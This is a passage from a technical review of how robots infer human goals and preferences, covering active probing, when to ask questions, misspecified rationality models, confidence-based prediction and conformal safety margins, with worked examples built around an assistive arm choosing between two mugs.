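Anyone who wants to build this planner should check its signs, because the published description is inconsistent. The robot chooses the future with the lowest total cost, and that total includes disagreement as a positive term. Taken literally, this would steer the robot away from critical decision points. For cooking, the paper replaces disagreement with the "dissimilarity" between the belief from past actions and the belief from planned ones, but says it computes this as cosine similarity, which is high when two beliefs match. Minimising similarity would favour futures that change the belief, so the program may do the right thing under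 the wrong name. The score for general steps has the same problem, since the robot is supposed to prefer them but the formula treats their generality as a cost. A formula that matched the stated aim would be

$$J = \lambda_1 C_{\text{task}} - \lambda_2 M$$

where the robot minimises *J* and the task cost $C_{\text{task}}$ is lower for steps that suit more recipes.

### Thirty recipes

The researchers tested the planner in simulation on 30 recipes, three times each. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any.

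| Method | How it chooses the robot's next step | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points, with history | Prefers general steps that lead to a revealing choice | 0.70 |
| Information gain | Tries to change the belief most, with a reward for fitting the likeliest recipe | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, without history | Looks for revealing situations but ignores earlier steps | 9.46 |
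| Bayesian Delegation | Helps with the task it thinks the person is doing | 11.0 |

With the full method, the robot usually stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through the meal. The version without history combined steps that don't appear together in any recipe, such as fetching both a glass and a mixing spoon. When the researchers removed the preference for general steps, the robot predicted the recipe poorly. When they kept only that preference, it predicted well but wasted steps by avoiding anything specific.

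The comparison probably exaggerates the method's advantage. Bayesian Delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time, and in this comparison it planned only two steps ahead. The information-gain robot took specific steps too early, and in a trial with a real robot it fetched an onion while the person was making a smoothie. The robot's choice of an onion gives no information about what the person wants, so a correct calculation of information gain would not give that choice a higher score. The network may have treated the robot's planned steps as evidence, which is the feedback error that Javdani and colleagues warned about in shared autonomy.

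The simulated cooks also followed the same task models that had produced the network's training data, so the robot was tested only on the kind of behaviour it was trained for. The cooks made no mistakes, never changed their minds and took strict turns with the robot, and neither side could choose to wait. A real person who is puzzled by the robot may stop and watch, and the method would then fail because it relies on the person to take the step that reveals the goal.

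The trials with a physical robot covered two meals, with one of the researchers as the partner. The method took one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the alternatives took seven to ten.

The same researchers tried critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek, where the other player does not want to help. The robot seeker shows itself so that the hider flees towards a place where the escape routes diverge. It then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. With a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker took 27 moves on average to catch it. A seeker that simply chased the hider took 24 more moves, because it kept provoking evasive moves that made it harder to estimate where the hider was heading.

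### Several people at once

With several people nearby, a robot also has to choose whom to probe. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adds up the information gain for everyone the robot can see. In the paper's simulation, a robot moves among walkers and estimates three personality traits from how they avoid others. The robot tends to approach strangers, because it has more to learn about them than about people it has already met.

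Probing reduced the error by an average of 29.2% and the remaining entropy by 79.9%, compared with only watching. It helped most when few people were around. On a ring-shaped path, probing cut the error by 52% with one walker but only 13% with 100, since people in a crowd are already constantly avoiding one another. Apart from some added noise, the walkers moved according to the same model the robot used to interpret them, so these figures do not measure how well a robot can infer a real person's character from their walk.

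### What an answer is worth

The robot could just ask the woman at the table which mug she wants. In the earlier example, when she was equally likely to want either mug, the robot's best move was forward between them, which left a cost of 5. Knowing her goal would lower that cost to 4, so a question is worth asking only if the delay and her annoyance together add less than 1.

The value of the answer stays at 1 until the robot is 80% sure, then falls. At 90%, turning towards the likelier mug has an average cost of 4.5, so the answer is worth 0.5. At 98%, it is worth 0.1.

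Unreliable answers are less useful. Suppose the room is noisy and the robot mishears one answer in five. If it starts from even odds, an answer would make it 80% sure, and at that point turning is no better than going forward. Asking would therefore save nothing, but a robot that maximises information gain might still ask because the answer would provide 0.28 bits of information.

By the same reasoning, if the swing towards the tea carries a penalty of 0.2, it is worthwhile only if her reaction indicates the right mug more than 84% of the time.

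Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built a search-and-rescue drone that weighs up its questions in this way. It considers only questions whose answers could change its route. The drone loses 10 points for each question, plus 1 for every object the question covers. If it needs to know whether it can pass through a fire and through smoke, it loses 12 points by asking about both in one question and 22 by asking two. Asking about the fire alone first therefore loses fewer points on average only if there is less than a 9% chance that the drone will have to ask about the smoke as well.

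In tests with a real drone and three spoken commands, a version that asked about every uncertainty averaged 2.7 questions, while the selective version averaged 1.3. Both always succeeded. A version that asked nothing succeeded a third of the time, because commands such as "get the medicine from the box" did not specify which box.

For other tasks, the drone stays silent and infers a person's next task from their position and direction of movement. With this method, a set of shared tasks took 20.6 seconds to finish, compared with 27.6 seconds when the drone always went to the nearest unfinished task. The researchers tested asking and watching on different tasks, so the results do not show whether asking is better. The drone also never moved to provoke a response. Fang and colleagues leave it to future work to have the drone switch from watching to asking when its confidence drops.

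Neither they nor Sadigh and colleagues compared a probe with a question on the same task, so the choice has to depend mostly on the situation. A car cannot ask the driver in the next lane whether they are distracted, and a distracted driver would be unlikely to give a reliable answer. At the table, a question seems better in most cases. The woman can name a goal that is not on the robot's list, and the robot does not need a model of how she reacts to a swinging arm. A probe makes more sense if she has difficulty speaking or is already talking to someone else.

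### When probing does harm

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In Ji and colleagues' simulation with a single walker, the probing robot had 2,029 close encounters with that person, compared with 82 for the robot that only watched. The researchers suggest giving more weight to avoiding collisions so that the robot just passes by, but it would then learn less. The cooking robot's probes are less open to this objection because they are also useful work, and someone who sees a robot collecting water has little reason to feel tested.

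Probing can also change what the robot is trying to measure. Sadigh and colleagues note that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when a car edges in. Similarly, if the arm moves towards the tea, the woman may settle for tea even if she wanted something else.

A more basic objection is that the robot has to interpret each reaction through its model of the person, which may be wrong. Suppose the model says that she will push back against the swing 90% of the time if she wants coffee and 10% of the time if she wants tea. She does nothing, so the robot becomes 90% sure that she wants tea. But if she is tired, or trusts the arm to correct itself, she might push back only 40% of the time when she wants coffee. The robot should then be only 60% sure that she wants tea. It expected the swing to provide 0.53 bits of information, but the swing provides only 0.09.

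Passive inference and probing depend on the same kind of model, but a robot that probes looks for situations in which people with different goals would react very differently. This helps if the model is slightly wrong, but less so if it is wrong about how people react to being probed, which ordinary recordings rarely show. A designer can reduce the harm by having the robot ask before it acts on a reaction that could have several causes, such as silence.

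The most serious objection to using such actions on the road is that they can be dangerous. Braking in front of a driver to find out whether they are distracted is riskiest when the driver is distracted. For this reason, Sadigh and colleagues kept collision avoidance in the car's reward, and they list safe exploration as an unsolved problem.

Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, propose discouraging the robot from gathering information through actions that may be unsafe. Their simulated car earns a bonus for actions that should change its belief about whether a driver is aggressive or conservative. They multiply the bonus by an estimate of the action's safety, based on how often a careful human driver took it in the same situation. An action the careful driver never took keeps 1% of its bonus, while one taken five times keeps half.

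The researchers ran each driving scenario 200 times with simulated drivers. When there was plenty of room, probing got the car to its destination sooner, and fewer than 2% of runs included a near miss, meaning a moment when the cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds. When the cars started close together and the robot car was moving fast, unrestricted probing led to many near misses. At an intersection, it caused them at a higher rate than the 35% the researchers took from an older study of everyday traffic. Limited probing led to significantly fewer near misses in all three dangerous scenarios, but the car took longer to learn what kind of driver it was facing.

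This method removes most of the reward for a dangerous probe but does not forbid it. The car could still cut in front of someone purely to save time, if it would save enough. A designer who wants to rule that out needs a separate safety limit that no reward can override.

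## When the assumed model of human rationality is wrong

Suppose the woman wants the coffee, which is on the right, but her hand slips and she pushes left once. How much the slip misleads the robot depends on the rationality parameter, β. The table uses the costs from the three-push example and starts from even odds.

| β | How often the model expects someone who wants coffee to push left | Belief in tea after the slip |
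|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% of pushes | 60% |
| 1 | 9% of pushes | 88% |
| 5 | About 1 push in 22,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the arm turns towards a mug once the robot is more than 80% sure she wants it. After the slip, the arm would keep moving forward with a β of 0.2, but would turn towards the wrong mug with a β of 1 or 5. One push to the right restores even odds in all three cases, so the harm depends on what the arm does before that push.

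### Too high a β does more harm than too low

Suppose her true β is 1, so that 88% of her sideways pushes are towards the mug she wants. A robot that ignores her pushes and stays at even odds has a log loss of 0.69. After one sideways push, a robot with the correct β averages 0.37. A robot that assumes a β of 0.2, which is too low by a factor of five, averages 0.56, still better than ignoring her. One that assumes a β of 5, too high by the same factor, averages 1.19, which is much worse.

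Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation. Their robot inferred a *reward function*, a set of numbers for how much a person likes or dislikes each thing that can happen, rather than picking a goal from a short list. Most research on wrong human models also uses reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function stays among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise designers who cannot measure β to guess low.

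Guessing a low β makes the robot slower to help. With a β of 0.2, it needs four more pushes to the right than to the left before it is 80% sure the person wants the coffee, compared with one more push at a β of 1.

### Errors that do not average out

Random slips tend to cancel out. With a β of 1, the woman pushes towards the mug she wants about seven times as often as towards the other one, so a few more pushes usually correct the robot's belief. Systematic errors keep shifting that belief in the same direction. Suppose she wants the coffee but first steers left to stay well clear of a hot kettle, and the robot's cost function ignores obstacles. After four such pushes, a robot with a β of 1 puts the probability that she wants the tea at 99.97%. With a β of 0.2, the probability is 83%, which is still high enough for the robot to turn the arm.

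Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, classified such errors by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner:

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here *V(s)* is the value of situation *s*, *P* is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s′*, and *r* is the immediate reward. The discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

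| Part changed | Kind of person | At the table |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Makes random slips | Her hand jerks left |
| Probabilities, *P* | Overestimates her control, or is too optimistic or pessimistic | She thinks the arm will always go exactly where she sends it |
| Reward, *r* | Minds losses more than she values equal gains | She takes a long detour to avoid a small risk of a spill |
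| Discount factor, γ, or number of steps planned | Is short-sighted | She heads straight for the mug and gets stuck behind the kettle |

They also simulated people who judge an experience by its best moment instead of its total reward.

### The wrong kind of irrationality

Chan and colleagues then tested how well a robot could infer each simulated person's reward function. In one set of tests, the robot watched up to 30 steps in each of 20 small random worlds and chose among 64 possible reward functions. If it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its inference could be worse than if it had kept its starting odds. Using the wrong model worsened the results by much more than they varied between biases when the robot had the right model.

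With the right model, some biased people's preferences were easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so watching them provided almost no information (0.006 bits out of a possible 2). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged, so watching them provided about 1 bit. A robot can use this information only if it knows how far ahead the driver plans.

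The robot didn't always need an exact model. It often did much better than with the noisy model when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed a slightly different form of short-sightedness from the real one.

The experiments used only simulated people and fixed the noisy model's β at 10. That value probably made the model look worse than necessary, because a β of zero would have left the starting odds unchanged. Some of the harm therefore came from overconfidence, which a designer can reduce without knowing what the bias is.

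### What fitting β can repair

Ghosal and colleagues tested this by fitting β to data. They gave each simulated person four known reward functions, watched five demonstrations of each, and chose the β that best explained the demonstrations. The robot then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more demonstrations.

Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with those who cared mostly about the best moment. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that was given the true bias. When people were extremely short-sighted, every reward function explained their behaviour about equally well, so the robot could not identify the right one with any setting of β. When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no reward function explained their behaviour well.

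The researchers also tested seven people on a navigation task with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations. It made little difference when they chose the better of two routes, because they answered almost perfectly. The same woman may therefore need a low β for her steering and a high one for her answers to "this mug or that one?" In simulations with a low β, such comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even when people were equally rational at both. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from one judgement to the next, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. It applies this to people comparing the outputs of language models, not to robots.

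Fitting β this way requires knowing what the person wants during calibration. If the robot doesn't know this and tries to learn the person's goal and bias together, it can end up with absurd explanations. When a woman pushes left, toward the tea, the robot could infer that she wants the tea, or that she wants the coffee and is doing everything she can to avoid it. In their 2024 critique of preference-based alignment, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem.

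Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest ruling out such explanations by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a program that similarly attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, and estimates a person's memory limits while watching them. However, the method assumes that both the person and the program know how the task works, and someone new to a robot arm often doesn't.

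### How far a small error can spread

Every model of human behaviour is at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can, but does not always. They measured the model's error by its divergence from the person's behaviour, which is the extra log loss from predicting her actions with the model instead of with their true probabilities.

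Their negative result applies when actions are continuous, as with the angle of a joystick. Suppose the robot has recorded a woman making one push, at an angle of exactly 31.41592 degrees. She behaves as the model predicts, except that when she wants coffee she is a billion times more likely to push at precisely that angle. If the range of angles affected is narrow enough, she will still almost never push there, so the model's divergence from her behaviour is tiny. Yet the recorded push is overwhelming evidence that she wants coffee. Because the robot's model doesn't include this quirk, the robot may infer that she wants tea.

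Given any recorded data, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior diverges from the robot's model by as little as they choose. The robot then infers a reward function whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. But this person departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to record, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

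Their positive result rules out quirks of this kind. If $\theta^*$ stands for the numbers in the true reward function, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones and *D* for the model's average divergence, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

One assumption is that a single set of reward numbers fits the person's behaviour best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which means that, for both the person and the model, a graph of any action's log probability against the reward numbers must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least *c*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The paper gives a simple navigation example that breaks this rule.

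The bound also covers only the expected error over many possible recordings, and *D* counts only the situations the person tends to visit. How useful the bound is depends on *c*. Suppose the reward function is a single number between 0 and 1 and the average divergence is 0.01. If *c* is 2, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1. If *c* is 0.02, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because the squared error can't exceed 1 anyway.

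Hong and colleagues also show that when a person has a false belief about how actions work, the resulting divergence is at most proportional to the size of the error in that belief, but the multiplier can be large. With three possible pushes, a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the person's beliefs about where a push leads could give a divergence of up to 6, about the same as from a model that gives a 0.25% probability to something the person always does. The theory therefore guarantees that better models lower the limit on the error, but not that a fairly good model is good enough.

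### Gridworld and Lunar Lander tests

The experiments were more encouraging than these limits. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth less. They had to avoid lava, and 30% of their moves went in an unintended direction. Some underestimated how often this happened, and others were short-sighted. As the assumed model diverged further from how these people behaved, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally.

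The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was, which is close to inferring a goal. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power and for players who were still learning.

Ten real people also played. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate their combined play, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-perfect player to create more and less accurate models of humans. The closer the model was to the imitation of real players, the more accurately the robot located the pad.

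However, each improvement in that test moved the model directly towards the right answer. Real designers might correct for gravity but miss another habit, and the experiment does not show that such a partial correction always helps. Combining all ten players also hid the differences between them.

### Wrong beliefs about discounting and dynamics

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which mistakes in a human model are harmless even in the worst case, given unlimited data. They counted a mistake as harmless if the robot still inferred a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. By this standard, no mistake is harmless if the model assumes perfect behaviour, but the Boltzmann model still works as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. If the robot must also correctly rank every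 possible way of behaving, including the bad ones, the only harmless mistake in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that neither model is robust to errors in the discount factor or the *dynamics*, meaning the assumptions about what each action does. For some reward functions, even the smallest error in either can produce an inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one.

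For example, suppose that moving the gripper over a saucer brings a reward of 900 and that moving it away one step later brings a penalty of 1,000. If the woman's discount factor is 0.9, the later penalty counts as 900 to her now, so the two cancel and have no effect on her behaviour. A robot that assumes 0.91 expects her to lose 10 by crossing the saucer, and one that assumes 0.89 expects her to gain 10. With a large enough reward and penalty, even a tiny error in the discount factor makes the robot's estimate of her gain or loss enormously wrong.

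People may not have a fixed discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over the near future and more gently after that.

Skalse and Abate also criticise the positive result of Hong and colleagues. They point out that in most real cases, more than one reward function fits the data equally well. They add that two reward functions can be numerically close and still recommend opposite behaviour, such as one that slightly penalises spills and one that slightly rewards them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over a huge range of reward functions, while Hong and colleagues describe an average under favourable conditions.

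### Choosing from a short list

The worst cases matter less when the robot only has to choose between two mugs, because the designer's list of goals contains nothing like "cross the saucer for 900 points, then lose 1,000". Skalse and Abate note that their result about discounting may no longer apply if each possible reward function rewards only a single event, such as grasping a particular mug.

The robot can also pick the right mug with inexact numbers. If the woman's pushes are independent, Bayes' rule will eventually favour the goal whose predictions are closest to how she actually pushes, so the model for coffee can be badly wrong as long as the model for tea is worse.

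Suppose that when she wants coffee, she pushes right 40% of the time, straight 35% and left 25%, and that these figures are mirrored when she wants tea. A model with a β of 1 predicts 67%, 24% and 9% for coffee. Twenty pushes for coffee would still typically include eight to the right and five to the left, which would lead the robot to assign coffee a 99.8% probability. But after a single push to the right, it would assign coffee 88% when the correct figure is only 62%. With a short list of goals, a rough model is therefore much better at ranking them than at estimating how confident the robot should be, and that confidence determines when the arm turns.

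Giving the robot a short list of possible goals doesn't prevent a wrong inference if the woman misunderstands the controls. If she faces the arm from across the table and confuses its left with her own, she will push left to reach the coffee, and each push will make the robot more confident that she wants the tea. Hong and colleagues cite unfamiliar controls as one reason a robot arm may infer the wrong goal.

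*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) tested short lists by comparing a program that expects efficient routes with one that learns how the agent behaves from seven example routes to each goal. Simulated agents crossed a small grid, and the programs saw only the first part of each route. The agents made wasteful turns in some tests and always preferred one of two equally short routes in another. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

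| Behaviour | Goals | Share of route seen | Expects efficient routes | Learns from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Extra turns | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Extra turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Extra turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Preferred route | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |

The program that expected efficient routes coped well with wasted movement when there were two goals, but it fell further behind when there were six. When the agents had a preferred route, it did no better than guessing, even with two goals and routes that were all as short as possible. The researchers chose the preferences to create this confusion, so the test doesn't show how common such confusion is. The learning program had also seen examples from the same kind of agent it was tested on.

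A robot can infer the wrong goal even when its model of human behavior is good. In a simulation in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), agents took nearly the shortest path, as the Boltzmann model assumed. Inference with that model was still correct only 34.8% of the time halfway along the path and 67.7% after 90% of it. A robot that guesses wrong halfway may simply not have seen enough of the path.

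A robot may also work with someone who is still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if the robot knows only that this person's average performance is approaching the best possible, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the others. Knowing the preferred action may be enough for the robot to choose a mug, but it would also need the ranking to judge how much delay the person would accept to avoid a spill.

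### Users with motor impairments

People with motor impairments are among those most likely to use an assistive arm, and the standard assumptions may fit them poorly. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that they may steer with head tilts, a sip-and-puff switch that responds to breath, or signals from their muscles or brain. Muscle and brain signals carry little information and take a lot of training to use reliably, and fatigue and interference distort them. Some of this is random noise, which a lower β can partly allow for, but a muscle that is weaker in one direction causes systematic error.

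Recent tests with people who have paralysis in their arms and legs provide little evidence about which human model works best. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), participants used muscle signals to control a mobile robot at home. By the last day, they finished tasks faster with shared autonomy than when steering alone, and their times varied less between attempts. They also found shared autonomy more usable and reported a similar workload. Shared autonomy helped most when they had to drive through several rooms and line the robot up with distant objects. When they could see the object up close, steering alone was sometimes just as fast.

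That study compared help with no help and did not compare different human models. A model fitted to each person might have helped users more, or the choice of model might have made no difference. Farhadi and colleagues, whose cursor system used a β fitted to recorded movements, leave adapting the system to individuals with different motor impairments for future work.

A designer could start by asking each user to steer to a few named targets and fitting β to the results, as Ghosal and colleagues did with known reward functions. The session would have to be short enough not to tire the user, which limits how precise the estimate can be. A value measured while the user is rested may also be too high an hour later, when their steering is less steady, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

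## Detecting a failing human model and limiting the harm

A robot with a fixed β trusts every push equally, even after the person's pushes have stopped making sense. It can instead estimate β during the task. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone in a room where someone is walking. The drone keeps a joint belief about the person's destination *g* and about ten possible values of β, and updates it after each movement:

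$$b_{\text{new}}(g,\beta) \propto P(a \mid s, g, \beta)\; b_{\text{old}}(g,\beta)$$

While she walks straight towards a known destination, high values of β explain her steps best and the predicted path is narrow. If she does something unlikely for every destination, low values become more probable and the prediction spreads out, so the drone leaves her more room. The researchers call β "model confidence", because a low value may only mean that she is avoiding a coffee spill that isn't in the drone's model. The belief about β also drifts slowly back towards even odds, so older steps count for less.

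### A left push followed by a right push

Suppose that β is either 0.2 or 5, both equally likely at first, and that the odds between tea and coffee are even. The woman pushes left, then right. Whichever mug she wants, one of the two pushes was a mistake:

$$P(\text{left, right} \mid \beta = 0.2) = 0.402 \times 0.269 = 0.108$$

$$P(\text{left, right} \mid \beta = 5) = 0.993 \times 0.000045 = 0.000045$$

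The first figure is about 2,400 times the second, so the probability that β is 0.2 rises to 99.96%. The two mugs are equally likely again, as they would be if β were fixed at either value. If her next push is to the left, a robot with β fixed at 5 assigns a 99.995% probability to her wanting the tea, while the robot that has been estimating β assigns only 60%. It no longer predicts her pushes precisely, so one push isn't enough to make it turn the arm.

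She may also have changed her mind. If the robot assumes a 10% chance of a change of goal between pushes, even a very reliable person could easily push left and then right, so the probability that β is 0.2 reaches only 69%. A robot should therefore consider a change of goal before it gives up on its human model. After detecting a change, the cooking robot built by Ghose and colleagues chooses steps that encourage the person to reveal the new goal.

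### Tests with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three simulated drones, one that estimated β and two that kept it fixed at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that was missing from the drone's map, the drone that estimated β usually kept further away from them and still arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal that was not on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances from them, but the drone that estimated β arrived several seconds sooner.

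The two fixed values were extremes, so a moderate fixed value might have done nearly as well. The people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't react to it.

The drone rejected any position with more than a 1% chance of a collision. It estimated the risk of a whole flight as the highest risk at any single moment, which the researchers admit is optimistic. Ten independent moments at 1% each would give an almost 10% chance of a collision, although the drone replans often and may avoid a danger as it develops.

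Robots using early versions of this method had to move slowly while they computed predictions, and demonstrations involved at most two people, according to Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their program simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and makes 125 predictions a second. They used it to steer a real robot among several people with different goals, though the program still needs a list of those goals.

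### When no listed goal fits

Pushes that are improbable under every listed goal are a sign that a goal is missing. Ordinary Bayesian updating discards this sign, but estimating β uses it. Suppose the missing goal is the sugar bowl, straight ahead beyond the gap between the mugs, and she pushes straight twice. After those two pushes, the probability that β is 0.2 also rises to 99.96%.

A low β does not show why the model failed, but the later pushes may. A person with a tremor will probably push in various directions, while someone who wants the sugar bowl will keep pushing straight. With a β of 0.2, six consecutive straight pushes would happen only about once in 800 attempts, so they suggest that the model is missing a goal.

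Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a rule in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every explanation in its model. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three things people might care about: an efficient path, the cup's height above the table and its distance from a laptop.

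When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right explanation a high β. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, β was low for every explanation. But from another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason.

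Adding explanations can make detection harder, because one may fit by accident. Bobu and colleagues also point out that their method cannot distinguish a missing explanation from a mistake in the Boltzmann model.

They suggest different responses for different jobs. A robot sharing a task with a person can stop and ask. A robot doing the task itself, with occasional corrections from a person, can ignore a correction it cannot explain, or it can average over β, which keeps its belief close to the starting odds when none of its hypotheses fit. Staying close to those odds is a sensible fallback because Chan and colleagues found that inference with the wrong model can be worse than no inference.

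In a study with 12 people, the arm made fewer unwanted changes to its behaviour when it estimated β than when β was fixed, provided the corrections concerned something missing from its model. Otherwise there was no significant difference. Participants noticed the improvement but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction does not learn what the person wanted. Ignoring a correction would also be dangerous if the person was pushing the arm away to protect herself.

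With a joystick-driven arm, it is usually safer to give control back to the user, as the system by Fu and colleagues does. Even when a proposed goal fits, that system takes no control until its belief exceeds 80%, and then it takes only 10%, so the user can always override it.

### Planning for every possible movement

A robot can avoid relying on a rationality model by planning for everything the person could physically do. If her top speed is *v*, then after *t* seconds she is somewhere within a distance *vt* of where she started, a region called her *reachable set*. A robot that stays out of this region cannot hit her, whatever her goal, as long as the assumed top speed and the sensor readings are right and the robot can carry out its plan.

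The set of positions a person could reach grows quickly. The room in the drone study was 3.66 metres square. Someone walking from its centre at 1 metre per second could reach any wall in 1.8 seconds and any corner in 2.6, after which no position in the room would be safe for the drone. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call planning against every permissible movement overly conservative.

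Planning this way is more practical over a fraction of a second than over an entire reach, where it would keep the arm away from both mugs. If a robot arm can stop in 0.1 seconds and a hand moves at up to 1 metre per second, the hand can travel only 10 centimetres before the arm stops. The designer must also allow for the arm's own stopping distance and any sensing delay.

### Margins based on past errors

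*Conformal prediction* gives up certainty in return for a smaller margin. The designer runs a forecaster on *n* recorded reaches that it was not trained on, measures each error and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For an acceptable failure rate α, the margin is the error in position *k*:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(\text{next error} \le e_{(k)}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 19 recorded reaches and a failure rate of 10%, *k* is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 4 centimetres, the robot adds 4 centimetres of clearance around the predicted hand. When the next error is ranked with the 19 recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18.

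This method works with any forecaster and doesn't assume that people act rationally. A poor forecaster gets a wide margin. The important assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning the new reach comes from the same mix of people and situations as the recorded reaches, so that no order of the errors is more likely than another.

The guarantee is also an average across users. If nine users in ten have steady hands and the margin covers 98% of their reaches, it could cover only 18% of the reaches of the tenth, who has a tremor, and still cover 90% overall.

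Crowds weaken the guarantee further, because there are more predictions that can fail. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, allow a 5% failure rate for each person at each of five future steps. For one person, the chance that at least one of the five predictions fails could be as high as 25%. For ten people, the same sum is 250%, so there is no guarantee that the robot will avoid all of them. A 95% guarantee for all ten people would require a failure rate of 0.1% for each prediction, and at least 999 recorded errors to set the margin.

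### When people react to the margin

Exchangeability fails if the robot's caution changes how people move. A designer may record pedestrians near a car that drives close to them, calculate a margin from the prediction errors and program the car to keep that distance. The pedestrians then behave differently, so the recorded errors no longer apply. Recording the pedestrians again produces a new margin, which changes the car's behaviour again.

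In a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car's margin was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path 90% of the time. When the researchers set the margin only once, it almost never did. When they recalculated it after each round of driving, it failed just as badly in the early rounds. They had deliberately left the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car out of the forecaster, which made the problem worse.

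They fixed the problem by limiting how far a change in the car's plan could shift the pedestrian's path, and adding that distance to the margin. The car then met the 90% target in every round, with a final margin about 44% wider than the one set only once. The method assumes that small changes in the car's plan cause only small changes in the pedestrian's path, but a real pedestrian may wait until the car slows slightly and then step out. Each round also used 1,000 simulated encounters, which would be hard to collect on a street.

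In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) found that a margin set only once can be too wide or too narrow. They simulated vehicles that had to get past each other. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle simulations, while all of them did in the three-vehicle simulations. Success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| | No margin | Margin set once | Margin and forecaster updated repeatedly |
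|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: success | 57% | 90.5% | 97% |
| Two vehicles: positions outside the margin (target 15%) | – | 0.3% | 4.1% |
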